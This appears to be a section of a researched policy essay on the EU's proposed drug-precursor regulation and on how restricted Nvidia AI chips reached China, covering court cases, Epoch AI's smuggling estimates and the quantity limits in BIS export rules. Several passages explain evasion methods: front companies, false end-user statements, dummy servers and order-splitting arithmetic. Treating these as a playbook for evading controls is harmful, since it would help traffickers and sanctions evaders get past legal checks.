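*Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (Bąkowski, 2026), from the European Parliament's research service, traces the difficulties of the EU's two precursor regulations to changes in the drug market that a list of individual substances was not designed to handle. The Commission had reached a similar view in a 2020 evaluation. Each time authorities list a substance, makers can "tweak some molecules", often faster than authorities can list the replacement.

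In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a single regulation with three categories. The examples come from its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2025).

| Category | Examples | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lawful uses, highest risk of diversion | Pseudoephedrine, P2P | Licence, secure premises and a named responsible officer |
| 2. Bulk chemicals, and some medicines in external trade | Acetone, medicines containing pseudoephedrine | Registration to import or export |
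| 3. Designer precursors | MAPA, 1-boc-4-piperidone | Ban, except for research and innovation |

The ban in Category 3 is the largest change. Designer precursors have almost no legitimate trade, but they are currently regulated through licences and sales records designed for chemicals with real customers. Under the proposal, a laboratory that wanted a small quantity would notify the authorities beforehand, and one that wanted more would need a licence and a justification. Category 3 includes 1-boc-4-piperidone, the chemical in the three-ton shipment that governments stopped in March 2025.

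The research exemption has a threshold, so smurfing is possible here too. Three laboratories under one owner could each notify a small amount. The Commission would be more likely to notice this than most authorities in this field, because all notifications would go into one central electronic system that also tracks quantities. The draft annex has a column for the threshold but gives no figures yet.

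Category 3 also has a separate part for "groups of substances identified in a generic way". The Commission compared three approaches to these groups and to the ban:

- keep within existing powers, with lighter rules for designer precursors inside the EU;
- ban them and define groups by a base molecule and a limited number of precise changes;
- require special licences in all cases and allow many more changes to the base molecule.

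It chose the middle approach. It expected the broadest one to achieve largely the same results at a higher cost, and some member states had warned that they might be unable to cope with such long lists.

Companies accepted the need for action but asked for a clear identification of every banned substance, ideally by its CAS number, a registry number for chemicals. The request is reasonable, because a supplier with 10,000 products can check them against a list of numbers in seconds, while checking them against the definition of a chemical family takes a chemist or special software. But the request can't be fully met, since a chemical that nobody has made yet may have no number. The draft annex gives no number for about a dozen of the roughly 30 designer precursors it lists individually.

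The Commission estimated that companies would spend a one-off €7.7 million making sure they don't stock a newly banned substance, or less than €2,000 for each of the roughly 4,000 active licences and registrations in the EU. Enforcement costs would rise by about 10 percent, while digital paperwork would save €25 million a year overall. The explanatory memorandum does not estimate how much less precursor would reach drug makers. The case for the ban therefore rests more on the reasoning about speed, which is sound, than on any measured effect.

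One of the savings the Commission wants, lifting the waiting period for pre-export notifications, looks unwise. The period gives an importing country 15 working days to object before the goods leave. Libya's officials found the forged permit during a waiting period of this kind. If exporters no longer have to wait, an importing country that needs a week to check a permit will often finish after the goods have left.

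### Where the EU proposal stands

On 4 November 2026 both of the EU's lawmaking bodies set out their positions, as Europa Press' *Los 27 y la Eurocámara fijan posiciones para endurecer la lucha antidroga* reported. National governments, meeting in the Council, supported the ban on designer precursors. They also want companies outside the EU to appoint a single representative inside it to obtain the licences and answer for breaches, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Council backs targeting drug precursors in sweeping crackdown*.

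Two committees of the European Parliament approved their version by 85 votes to four, with six abstentions. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* describes several additions. Online marketplaces would have to check a seller's authorisation before publishing a listing. Companies would have to report suspicious transactions and thefts involving unlisted precursors. A member state could temporarily restrict a new substance that posed a serious or imminent threat, while the Commission took up to three months to assess whether to restrict it across the EU.

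The last of these would speed up controls the most, because a country that found a new precursor in a raided lab could act at once instead of spending two years persuading the others. It would also bring back the differences between national rules that the single regulation is meant to remove, and for a few months a buyer could order from a neighboring country.

By 13 November Parliament and Council were negotiating the final text, according to *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* from the automated tracker BILL·legislative alert. Most of the rules would apply three years after the regulation enters into force, which means 2030 if the two sides agree in 2027. Until then the EU will go on listing chemicals under the present rules. According to 5min.at's *Neue Drogen-Welle?*, Austria's finance ministry does not yet know how many extra staff it will need to deal with whole groups of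 substances, and it expects the central electronic system to start in 2029.

### Watch lists

INCB keeps a surveillance list of chemicals that are outside the treaty's tables but that drug makers are known to use. The list names substitutes for controlled precursors, and its extended definitions cover their common derivatives, so it has included families of chemicals for some time. In 2024 and 2025 INCB added cutting agents, precursors of new psychoactive substances, and precursors of nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids.

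INCB can change the list without a vote or a 180-day wait. It recommends actions to governments and companies, such as looking more closely at an order, but they don't have to follow its recommendations.

About 50 countries have put at least one chemical from outside the tables under national control, and 66 governments have reported seizing such chemicals. So at least a dozen governments have seized unlisted chemicals even though, as far as INCB knew, they controlled none. They may have used other laws, such as those against false customs declarations. Their officials evidently recognised the chemicals as suspicious, which a watch list is meant to help them do.

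Publishing a detailed list of chemical relatives helps sales clerks spot suspicious orders, but it also shows traffickers what officials are looking for. INCB sends its list to national authorities, and companies have to request it from those authorities, which a small distributor that has never heard of INCB is unlikely to do.

### Catch-all duties and equipment

A catch-all duty applies to any chemical if there is reason to think it will go into illegal drugs. It resembles the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention and has the same weakness, which is that somebody has to discover the purpose. Since 2013 EU law has explicitly allowed national authorities to act against suspicious transactions in unlisted precursors, but the 2020 evaluation found that the clause needed strengthening.

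The Commission's draft would make it easier to use by naming two grounds for suspicion: the goods carry a wrong label and a wrong customs description, or a new EU database of precursors lists the substance as having no known legitimate use. A port officer can check both without knowing the buyer's intentions. A tester might confuse an honest labelling mistake with a deliberate one, but there is little doubt when the mislabelled chemical also has no known lawful use.

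Neither ground helps if nobody inspects the shipment. Authorities in and around West Asia seize large quantities of captagon, tablets that contain amphetamine, so the makers must be getting the chemicals from somewhere. Yet for 2023 those authorities reported no seizures of amphetamine precursors.

Governments can also track equipment, because a maker who changes precursors still needs reaction vessels, glassware and tablet presses. Article 13 of the 1988 Convention calls for states to prevent trade in equipment for illegal drug making, but lets them choose the measures. INCB has a monitoring list of equipment and is working with the World Customs Organization on separate customs codes for some of it. Officials reported more than 500 incidents through PICS in the year to November 2024, and 130 of them involved equipment.

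A tablet press, however, lasts for years, while a lab needs new chemicals every week. A precursor seller who misses one suspicious order may catch the next, but a press seller probably has only one chance to spot a suspicious buyer. Equipment controls may be more useful for tracing a lab after police find a machine than for stopping the first sale.

### China's export licences

Much of the pressure to control fentanyl precursors has fallen on China, whose companies supply many of the ones Mexican producers use. China has sometimes been slow to apply the treaty's new listings. It controlled the three fentanyl precursors that states added in 2022 only in September 2024, almost two years after the international control took effect. It controlled the two added in 2024 about seven months after the international control took effect.

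On 10 November 2025 the Chinese government went beyond the treaty and began requiring a special licence to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Mexico or Canada. The United States cut its fentanyl-related tariff on Chinese goods from 20 to 10 percent the same day. Presidents Trump and Xi had met in South Korea eleven days earlier.

A shipment that needs a licence can't go ahead by default when nobody answers, as it can under a pre-export notification. The Chinese authorities can also refuse it without waiting for a foreign official to respond.

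The rule's weak point is that it applies only to certain destinations. A trafficker in Mexico could have the chemicals sent to a front company in a fourth country and bring them in from there, much as Mississippi residents drove to Alabama for cold medicine. Chinese export figures would give some warning, since a sudden rise in sales of the 13 chemicals to Mexico's southern neighbours would be hard to explain. The rule also covers only specific chemicals, so a producer can get around it with a designer precursor. It was part of a trade deal and may not outlast that deal.

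### Do controls only move production?

The history of methamphetamine supports the pessimists. Makers switched from P2P to ephedrine, then to pseudoephedrine, back to P2P, and then to chemicals that nobody had needed before. By then the drug was purer and cheaper than when pharmacies first had to lock up their cold tablets. Some critics would add that the controls helped create the industrial producers by removing their smaller competitors.

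The last charge is hard to test because Mexican imports were already growing before the American retail limits. The rest of the argument leaves out the controls' interim effects. Prices rose for a time after Mexico's restrictions. American retail limits closed about a third of small labs, and Mississippi's prescription rule probably closed many more. A person cooking in a trailer can't order a custom-made chemical from a factory abroad. Substitution takes chemists, money and a supplier willing to take a risk, so mostly large makers manage it.

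Precursor controls are therefore good at protecting children and neighbours from household labs, but they seldom keep a drug scarce for long, and a government that expects them to will be disappointed every few years.

Blemings and Cunningham's title contrasts temporary gains with permanent costs, which describes the remaining problem well. If a control causes a two-year shortage but requires twenty years of paperwork, its burden grows each year relative to its benefit. Repealing old controls isn't obviously the answer, though, because makers do return to chemicals they once abandoned. They returned to P2P almost three decades after the United States had restricted it, and they would presumably return to bulk ephedrine if they could buy it freely again.

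A ban on designer precursors is easier to justify. It may also work for only a year or two before makers find a chemical outside the banned family. But apart from a few research laboratories, nobody has a lawful reason to buy these precursors, so keeping the ban after that costs honest companies very little.

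## How restricted AI chips have been diverted

Chinese companies that want the best American AI chips have fewer substitutes than drug makers, who can often replace an unavailable precursor with a close chemical relative. Nvidia, the US company that designs most of these chips, released a weaker model, the H20, to comply with the export limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth. But anyone who wants a restricted model without a licence has to get someone else to buy it under false pretences.

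The restricted chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which are good at training and running AI models because they do many calculations at once. Companies such as Dell and Super Micro build them into servers. In October 2022 the US government began requiring licences to export the most powerful ones to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. The stated purpose was to keep China from using the chips for military modernisation (including nuclear weapons), intelligence gathering and surveillance, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). China's embassy in Washington calls such controls an abuse. The United States loosened the limits a little in January 2026, when it approved sales of one powerful chip, the H200, to China under conditions, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip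 fraud*.

In the documented cases, a few companies bought nearly all the diverted chips in large orders. This resembles how Clifton Pharmaceuticals bought ephedrine powder, in huge orders that a real business might place. Methamphetamine makers bought cold tablets differently, with many people each buying a little.

The chip counts in the table come from *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power.

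| Case | Chips | Value | Companies placing the orders | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | About 80,000 | $2.5 billion | 1 | One guilty plea, one trial due in March 2027, one fugitive |
| Singapore | About 15,600 | $390 million | 4 | Charges pending |
| Hao Global, Texas | 1,776 believed to have reached China | $160 million, including chips that never left | 1 | Guilty plea |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | None, because the orders failed | $170 million for the first order | Invented buyers in Thailand | Charged in March 2026 |

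### One customer and $2.5 billion

The largest case involves a single buyer in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and told the manufacturer that it would use them itself. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

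The manufacturer was Super Micro, which is not a defendant. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, its co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor they describe as a "fixer". They allege that Liaw and Chang told Company-1's executives what to order.

About one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the alleged front company, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), and nobody tried to make the orders look small. Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growing purchases, put holds on shipments and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make Company-1 seem to have enough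 data-centre space for everything it was buying.

The group also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers for the auditors to count. Before a visit by Commerce Department inspectors in December 2025, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

An aggregation rule would not have helped here, because every order was in one company's name. Super Micro had the list, the record and the checker, but prosecutors allege that two senior people were working against the checker.

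On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* names the Chinese technology company Alibaba as the reported recipient of the servers. Alibaba denies this.

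### Four companies in Singapore

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip-off. Prosecutors there have charged three related companies, known as the Aperia Group, and a fourth company, Luxuriate Your Life, which Li Ming controlled. Epoch AI values the Aperia servers at about $250 million and those linked to Li at about $140 million.

Between November 2023 and February 2025, Aperia's managers allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li allegedly told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to other companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. The servers went on to Malaysia. Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that they might contain Nvidia chips and that it was unclear whether Malaysia was their final destination. The Straits Times reported in July 2026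 that Alan Wei, Aperia's former chief executive, and the Aperia companies were contesting all the charges.

In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 counts of acquiring criminal proceeds. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that Superphi and NJ Global Financial, two companies linked to Shi, allegedly took 917 servers worth more than $100 million from Aperia in 41 transactions over about ten months. Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

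That averages 22 servers and about $2.4 million per transaction. This probably isn't smurfing, although it looks more like it than anything else in the court cases. The manufacturers had already sold these servers to Aperia, so splitting the later sales hid nothing from them. The reported charges include no allegation that anyone kept a transaction below a limit. A reseller who passed on stock as it arrived would leave the same record.

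Aperia's purchases from three manufacturers are a better example of how splitting can help a buyer. None of the three could see how many servers the group was buying in total. Aperia may have been buying whatever it could get rather than trying to hide the total, but the sellers would have known no more in either case.

### Sales that never met an export check

Alan Hao Hsu ran Hao Global, a company near Houston that bought H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney describing Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and people with ties to China. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026.

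The supplier didn't need an export licence because a sale from North Carolina to Texas isn't an export. The first export check came when the chips were about to leave the country. By then, the people best placed to ask why a company with no assets needed so many AI chips had been paid. The check relied on shipping papers that Hsu's side filled in, which described the chips as "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers".

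Investigators seized some of the chips and said they had kept about $100 million worth from going overseas. If the $160 million total includes those, the 1,776 chips believed to have reached China were worth about $60 million, or roughly $34,000 each.

In another case involving an American front company, prosecutors in Florida allege that Hon Ning Ho and a partner used a sham estate agency in Tampa to ship 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers and one of 50 H200 chips, according to Gerut. Four people face charges in the case.

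The Texas and Florida shipments total about 2,200 chips, or 1.4 percent of the chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Buying inside the United States therefore seems to be a small part of the known trade. Its share of undetected diversions may be larger, because officials have no export papers to check after a domestic sale until the chips are leaving the country.

### Two orders that failed

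In October 2023 Tommy Shad English of Atlanta allegedly ordered 750 servers worth $170 million from a Californian hardware company, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Of these servers, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English and his alleged partners, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng, presented the buyers as companies in Thailand. A company's compliance checks stopped the order.

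The group then allegedly tried to order 500 servers, two-thirds as many as in the blocked order, instead of splitting the purchase among many customers. That deal also failed. This is the only one of the four cases that shows what buyers did after a check had stopped a large order.

In March 2024 Kelly also allegedly drafted a message seeking partners who could find buyers for Nvidia chips or arrange a front company. Zheng told him to remove every reference to China. More partners could have meant more companies buying chips, but the messages Gerut describes include no plan to keep each order small. When she wrote in May 2026, prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges.

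### Six chips at a time

Reporters have found a trade in much smaller lots inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Epoch AI's list includes a college student who dealt in six A100s and a merchant in Shenzhen who dealt in 60. The list also draws on investigations by the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*. In July 2024 the *Journal* reported more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips online, many selling dozens a month, and the *Times* found a similar number the following month. One vendor told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

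This is the best evidence for small-scale buying, but it mostly shows how chips are sold. A distributor who sells 40 chips a month might get them from 40 travellers or from one large shipment that a broker split up. Epoch AI is also unsure how much of the distributors' stock came from large operations.

A rough calculation suggests that small lots could matter without dominating the trade. If each of 70 distributors sold 50 chips a month, together they would sell 42,000 a year, about a quarter of the 169,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024. The figure of 50 is invented, and some of those chips surely came from large orders.

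Among the cases with a chip count, large buyers account for almost all the chips. Super Micro and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, make up about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The three cases with fewer than 500 chips add up to 466, or 0.3 percent. But prosecutors and journalists are most likely to find and count large cases, so the list may miss chips diverted through small, split purchases.

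### How many chips got through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate covers only hardware that entered China, not computers that Chinese companies rent abroad, which US rules generally allow.

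The researchers approached the total from two directions and then blended the results, giving more weight to the first.

| Approach | What they multiplied or adjusted | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Chips in known allegations, reduced for false or overstated claims and raised for cases nobody has found | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | Number of sellers in China times yearly sales per seller, raised for chips that bypass sellers | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
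| Combined | A weighted blend of the two | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The weakest input to Epoch AI's estimate is the share of smuggling that has been detected. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 125,000 if they caught 80 percent and a million if they caught 10 percent. Epoch AI's main text uses a range of 10 to 80 percent, while a note gives 10 to 60. Both have a median of about 25 percent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either, and there is no good way to tell yet.

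The allegations are also uncertain. Megaspeed accounts for about 111,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list. The company had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at its sites. The Megaspeed figure is based on that gap of about 50,000 chips, which are not necessarily in China. Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business, and Singapore's authorities found insufficient evidence that its former chief executive had committed a crime, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025*. Epoch AI accounts for this uncertainty by letting the Megaspeed figure go as low as zero in its simulations.

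The model assumes that a typical reseller sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It uses counts of resellers from 2024 because fewer reporters counted them in 2025.

Two earlier estimates are roughly in line with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were diverted in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. All three could share the same mistake, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the think tank's method.

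The low end of Epoch AI's range roughly matches the known allegations, so it is a reasonable floor if most of them are true. The median is an informed guess that includes diversion nobody has detected.

### Nvidia's answer

In December 2025 Nvidia called reports of this kind of smuggling "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. Three months later prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, and Sun has since admitted his part.

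By May 2026 Nvidia was making a different argument. Its spokesperson told Gerut that diversion was "a recipe for failure" because the company does not service or support diverted systems, and called enforcement "rigorous and effective". Nvidia also said its due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers.

Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so buyers evidently think they are worth having without support, though losing it must be a nuisance to anyone running thousands of chips. Sellers' checks have sometimes worked, as with the failed $170 million order. But they don't seem effective overall, since $510 million worth of servers allegedly reached China from one customer within a few weeks.

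The Tribune's *Scandal-hit Jensen Huang quits as Nvidia CEO* says Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of his relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive. It quotes Nvidia as saying it has "no reason to believe" that the matter compromised national security or the company's secrets. Nvidia's statement did not address the smuggling allegations.

### Is anyone smurfing yet?

None of these cases shows smurfing in the strict sense, in which a buyer keeps each order below a threshold. The closest are the Singapore transactions, the purchases from three manufacturers, and the small dealers in China, but each has a simpler explanation.

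Buyers have had little reason to split their orders, because they lied about who would use the chips, and that lie worked as well for a thousand servers as for ten. One large order also takes less work to arrange than several small ones placed through different front companies, since each company needs its own paperwork and a contact person.

That could change if sellers began checking large orders more carefully, as one case suggests. A broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. Buyers who learn that large orders lead to inspections have a reason to place smaller ones.

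Suppose that William's order was for 2,400 chips, the number Epoch AI lists for him, and that orders of 300 would have escaped inspection. He would have needed eight front companies. If each cost $200,000 to set up and run, they would have cost $1.6 million in total. At the markups Epoch AI describes, the chips would have cost $60 million to $80 million, so splitting the order would have added only 2 or 3 percent. Methamphetamine makers hired smurfs even though, in the earlier example, doing so raised the cost per gram almost twelvefold.

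Smaller orders would also make the cover story easier to believe. Company-1 allegedly needed false leases to explain where it was keeping billions of dollars' worth of servers, whereas a company with 300 chips could say they were in a rented room.

The forecast that buyers would turn to smurfing is reasonable, but it is based on costs and on what happened with cash and cold medicine, not on anything prosecutors have found in the chip trade. The case of English and his partners is slight evidence against it, since they allegedly responded to a failed order with another very large one. Split purchases might also be harder to hide than they were at pharmacies, because only a few manufacturers sell these servers. Eight new customers asking one manufacturer for the same model in the same month would be easier to notice than twenty strangers buying cold tablets.

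## How chip export rules count quantities

Splitting an order helps a buyer only if someone treats one large order differently from several small ones. Nvidia does this in its on-site inspections, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, mostly hasn't done so in its rules. The oldest limits are based on the computing power of a single chip, and the only rule that would have given each buyer a yearly allowance never operated.

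### Limits on a single chip

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,830.

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it scored at least 4,800 on this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Because a chip had to reach both limits, Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by slowing the link without reducing computing power.

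| Chip | TPP | Link speed | How it relates to the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Built for China under the 2022 limits, restricted from October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,830 | 900 GB/s | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,830 | 400 GB/s | Built for China under the 2022 limits, restricted from October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Built for China under the 2023 limits, restricted from April 2025 |

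The A800 appeared about a month after the first rule, and BIS took a year to respond. In October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also set lower limits for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Without these limits, a designer could have avoided the licence requirement by splitting one powerful chip into several weaker ones. A quarter of an H100 would score about 3,960, which is under 4,800, but it would still need a licence because it would be as dense as the whole chip.

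Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just below one of the new limits, 2,400. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, because of its fast memory and links, which TPP doesn't measure. That July the government changed course and said it would grant licences.

This is substitution of the kind seen with designer precursors, but the second round cost the buyer more than the first. An A800 had all the computing power of an A100, while an H20 had about 15 percent of an H100's. (It was still good at running finished AI models, which depends heavily on memory.)

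None of these limits restricted the number of chips. Rules about totals came later, and each adds up something different.

| Rule or bill | What it adds up | Over whom | Period | Who does the adding | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters rule, October 2023 | Nothing, because one chip is enough | Every company under a Chinese parent | None | The seller checks ownership | In force |
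| Low-volume exception, January 2025 | TPP bought | Every company under one parent | Calendar year | The buyer | Never enforced, rescinded |
| Country allocation, January 2025 | TPP installed | One country | 2025 to 2027 | BIS | Never enforced, rescinded |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | TPP of one chip model | All buyers in China and Macau | Since the model's US launch | The exporter | In force |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | TPP rented out | Chinese companies using one data centre or several linked ones | At any one time | The data centre and its supplier | In force |
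| Chip Security Act | Nothing, because it checks where chips are | Each exported chip | Continuing | Depends on the method | Not law |

### 1,700 chips a year

The AI Diffusion Rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It had several exceptions. The one for small buyers, called Low Processing Performance, allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year to a single "ultimate consignee". In H100s, that is:

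26,900,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 1,700 chips

BIS considered amounts below this too small to present a significant national security risk.

Under the low-volume exception, a buyer's purchases from every exporter counted toward one limit, however many shipments there were and whoever handled them on the way. An American chemical distributor, by contrast, counts only its own sales to a customer in a month. The rule defined the ultimate consignee as the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so if three subsidiaries of one group had each bought 600 chips from a different seller, their combined 1,800 would have exceeded the limit.

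The parent test had one exception. An owner headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied countries and territories could count chips against the limit of the company that would operate them. A British firm that placed its chips with ten separate operators could therefore have used ten allowances. The exception didn't cover sales through distributors, so resellers could not have used it unless they claimed to be the final owner.

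### Asking the buyer to count

An exporter can't see what a buyer has bought elsewhere, so the rule made the buyer add up its own purchases. The exporter had to get a signed certificate from the buyer before shipping and send BIS a copy within 30 days of the export. A buyer that reached 26.9 million TPP had to email BIS.

The certificate's wording had a flaw. BIS's explanation of the rule describes a promise that the new order would not take the buyer over the limit, but under the regulation's text, the buyer had to certify only that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP. A company with 1,600 chips could have truthfully signed that statement to buy another 1,600, and the seller would have had a correct certificate on file even though the purchase broke the limit.

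BIS would have had trouble checking the totals from the certificates alone, because the form asked for a description of the goods but not the number. Exporters had to report any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, separately and in advance. A buyer could have avoided that report by splitting a year's allowance into nine shipments of 188 chips.

Export filings would have been a better source. The notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* gave exporters a code to mark low-volume shipments in the government's electronic filing system, so officials could have searched for the code and totalled the chips by buyer. But resales from a warehouse abroad don't appear in American export filings.

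Because the limit reset with the calendar year, a buyer could also have taken 1,700 chips on 31 December and another 1,700 the next day.

### Totals for countries and large companies

Buyers who wanted more than the exception allowed could apply for licences, which counted towards a fixed limit for each country. For most countries, the limit was 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

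Large data-centre companies could instead apply for approval as "validated end users". One type of approval gave a company its own allowance in each country, starting at the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rising to 320,000 in 2027. These chips did not count towards the country's total, so a single approved company could eventually have installed more than six times as many chips as all the country's ordinary licence holders combined.

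Companies from the allied group could get a broader approval, with limits set as shares of their computing power. They could put no more than 25 percent outside the group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

The fixed allowances counted the chips installed at a given time, not the chips bought. A chip stopped counting once a company lost it, wore it out or resold it. This makes sense for limiting a country's computing power, but a diverter could buy chips, pass them on and then buy more under the same allowance. The approved companies had to account for their chips to BIS twice a year, which would have revealed a steady outflow if they reported it honestly.

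Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS announced days beforehand that it wouldn't enforce the rule, so nobody knows how well its provisions would have worked.

### The worldwide draft that BIS did not adopt

After the withdrawal, a company in Singapore or Malaysia without a Chinese parent could generally buy any number of chips without a licence. This explains why the buyers in the known smuggling cases didn't split their orders to stay under an official threshold.

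In early 2026 the press reported on a draft that would again have required licences worldwide, with lighter treatment for up to 1,000 chips. BIS did not adopt it in that form. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the replacement BIS issued in November 2026 requires licences for particular countries and for a particular use of the chips.

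A 1,000-chip tier would have given buyers a strong reason to split their purchases, unless the rule had specified whether the 1,000 chips were counted per order, per company or across all companies with the same owner.

### Half of what Americans buy

The H200 rule of January 2026 instead counts chips across a whole country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips going to China and Macau. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The last condition excludes chips newly designed to fit the limits, which prevents a repeat of the H20.

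The exporter has to show that the total computing power of a chip model sent to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers have received since the model's launch. If American customers have received 600,000 H200s, exporters could send up to 300,000 to China and Macau. If the American figure later reached 900,000, exporters could send another 150,000.

Splitting an order among Chinese companies doesn't avoid this cap, because all their purchases count toward one total. The rule sets no separate limit for individual buyers.

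The rule is less clear about whose exports go into the total. Both Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers might apply for licences, and an exporter may not know its competitors' sales. If three exporters each compared only their own Chinese sales with the full American figure of 600,000, each could claim to be allowed 300,000 chips, or 900,000 together. BIS can prevent this because it sees every application, and the rule commits it to checking the exporters' figures.

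The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to records that a congressional committee chairman released in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If all these approvals fell under the 50 percent cap, American customers must have received at least 1.76 million chips of the same models. No approved chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China, so the cap remains largely untested.

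### Adding up by parent company

Since October 2023, BIS has treated a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The test also covers Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China.

This rule aggregates purchases by owner, with a threshold of zero. A Chinese group gains nothing by splitting an order among subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, because each needs a licence for its first chip. American banks, by contrast, presume that companies with a common owner are separate.

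The rule had little effect while companies doubted that it still applied. Those doubts grew after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, and some Chinese firms bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May 2026, BIS guidance restated that firms with a Chinese parent need a licence "even if the entities themselves are located outside" China (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy*, 2026). One source told the *South China Morning Post* that the subsidiaries had probably bought hundreds of thousands of chips. If that guess is even roughly right, they bought as many chips as were involved in all the alleged smuggling on Epoch AI's list.

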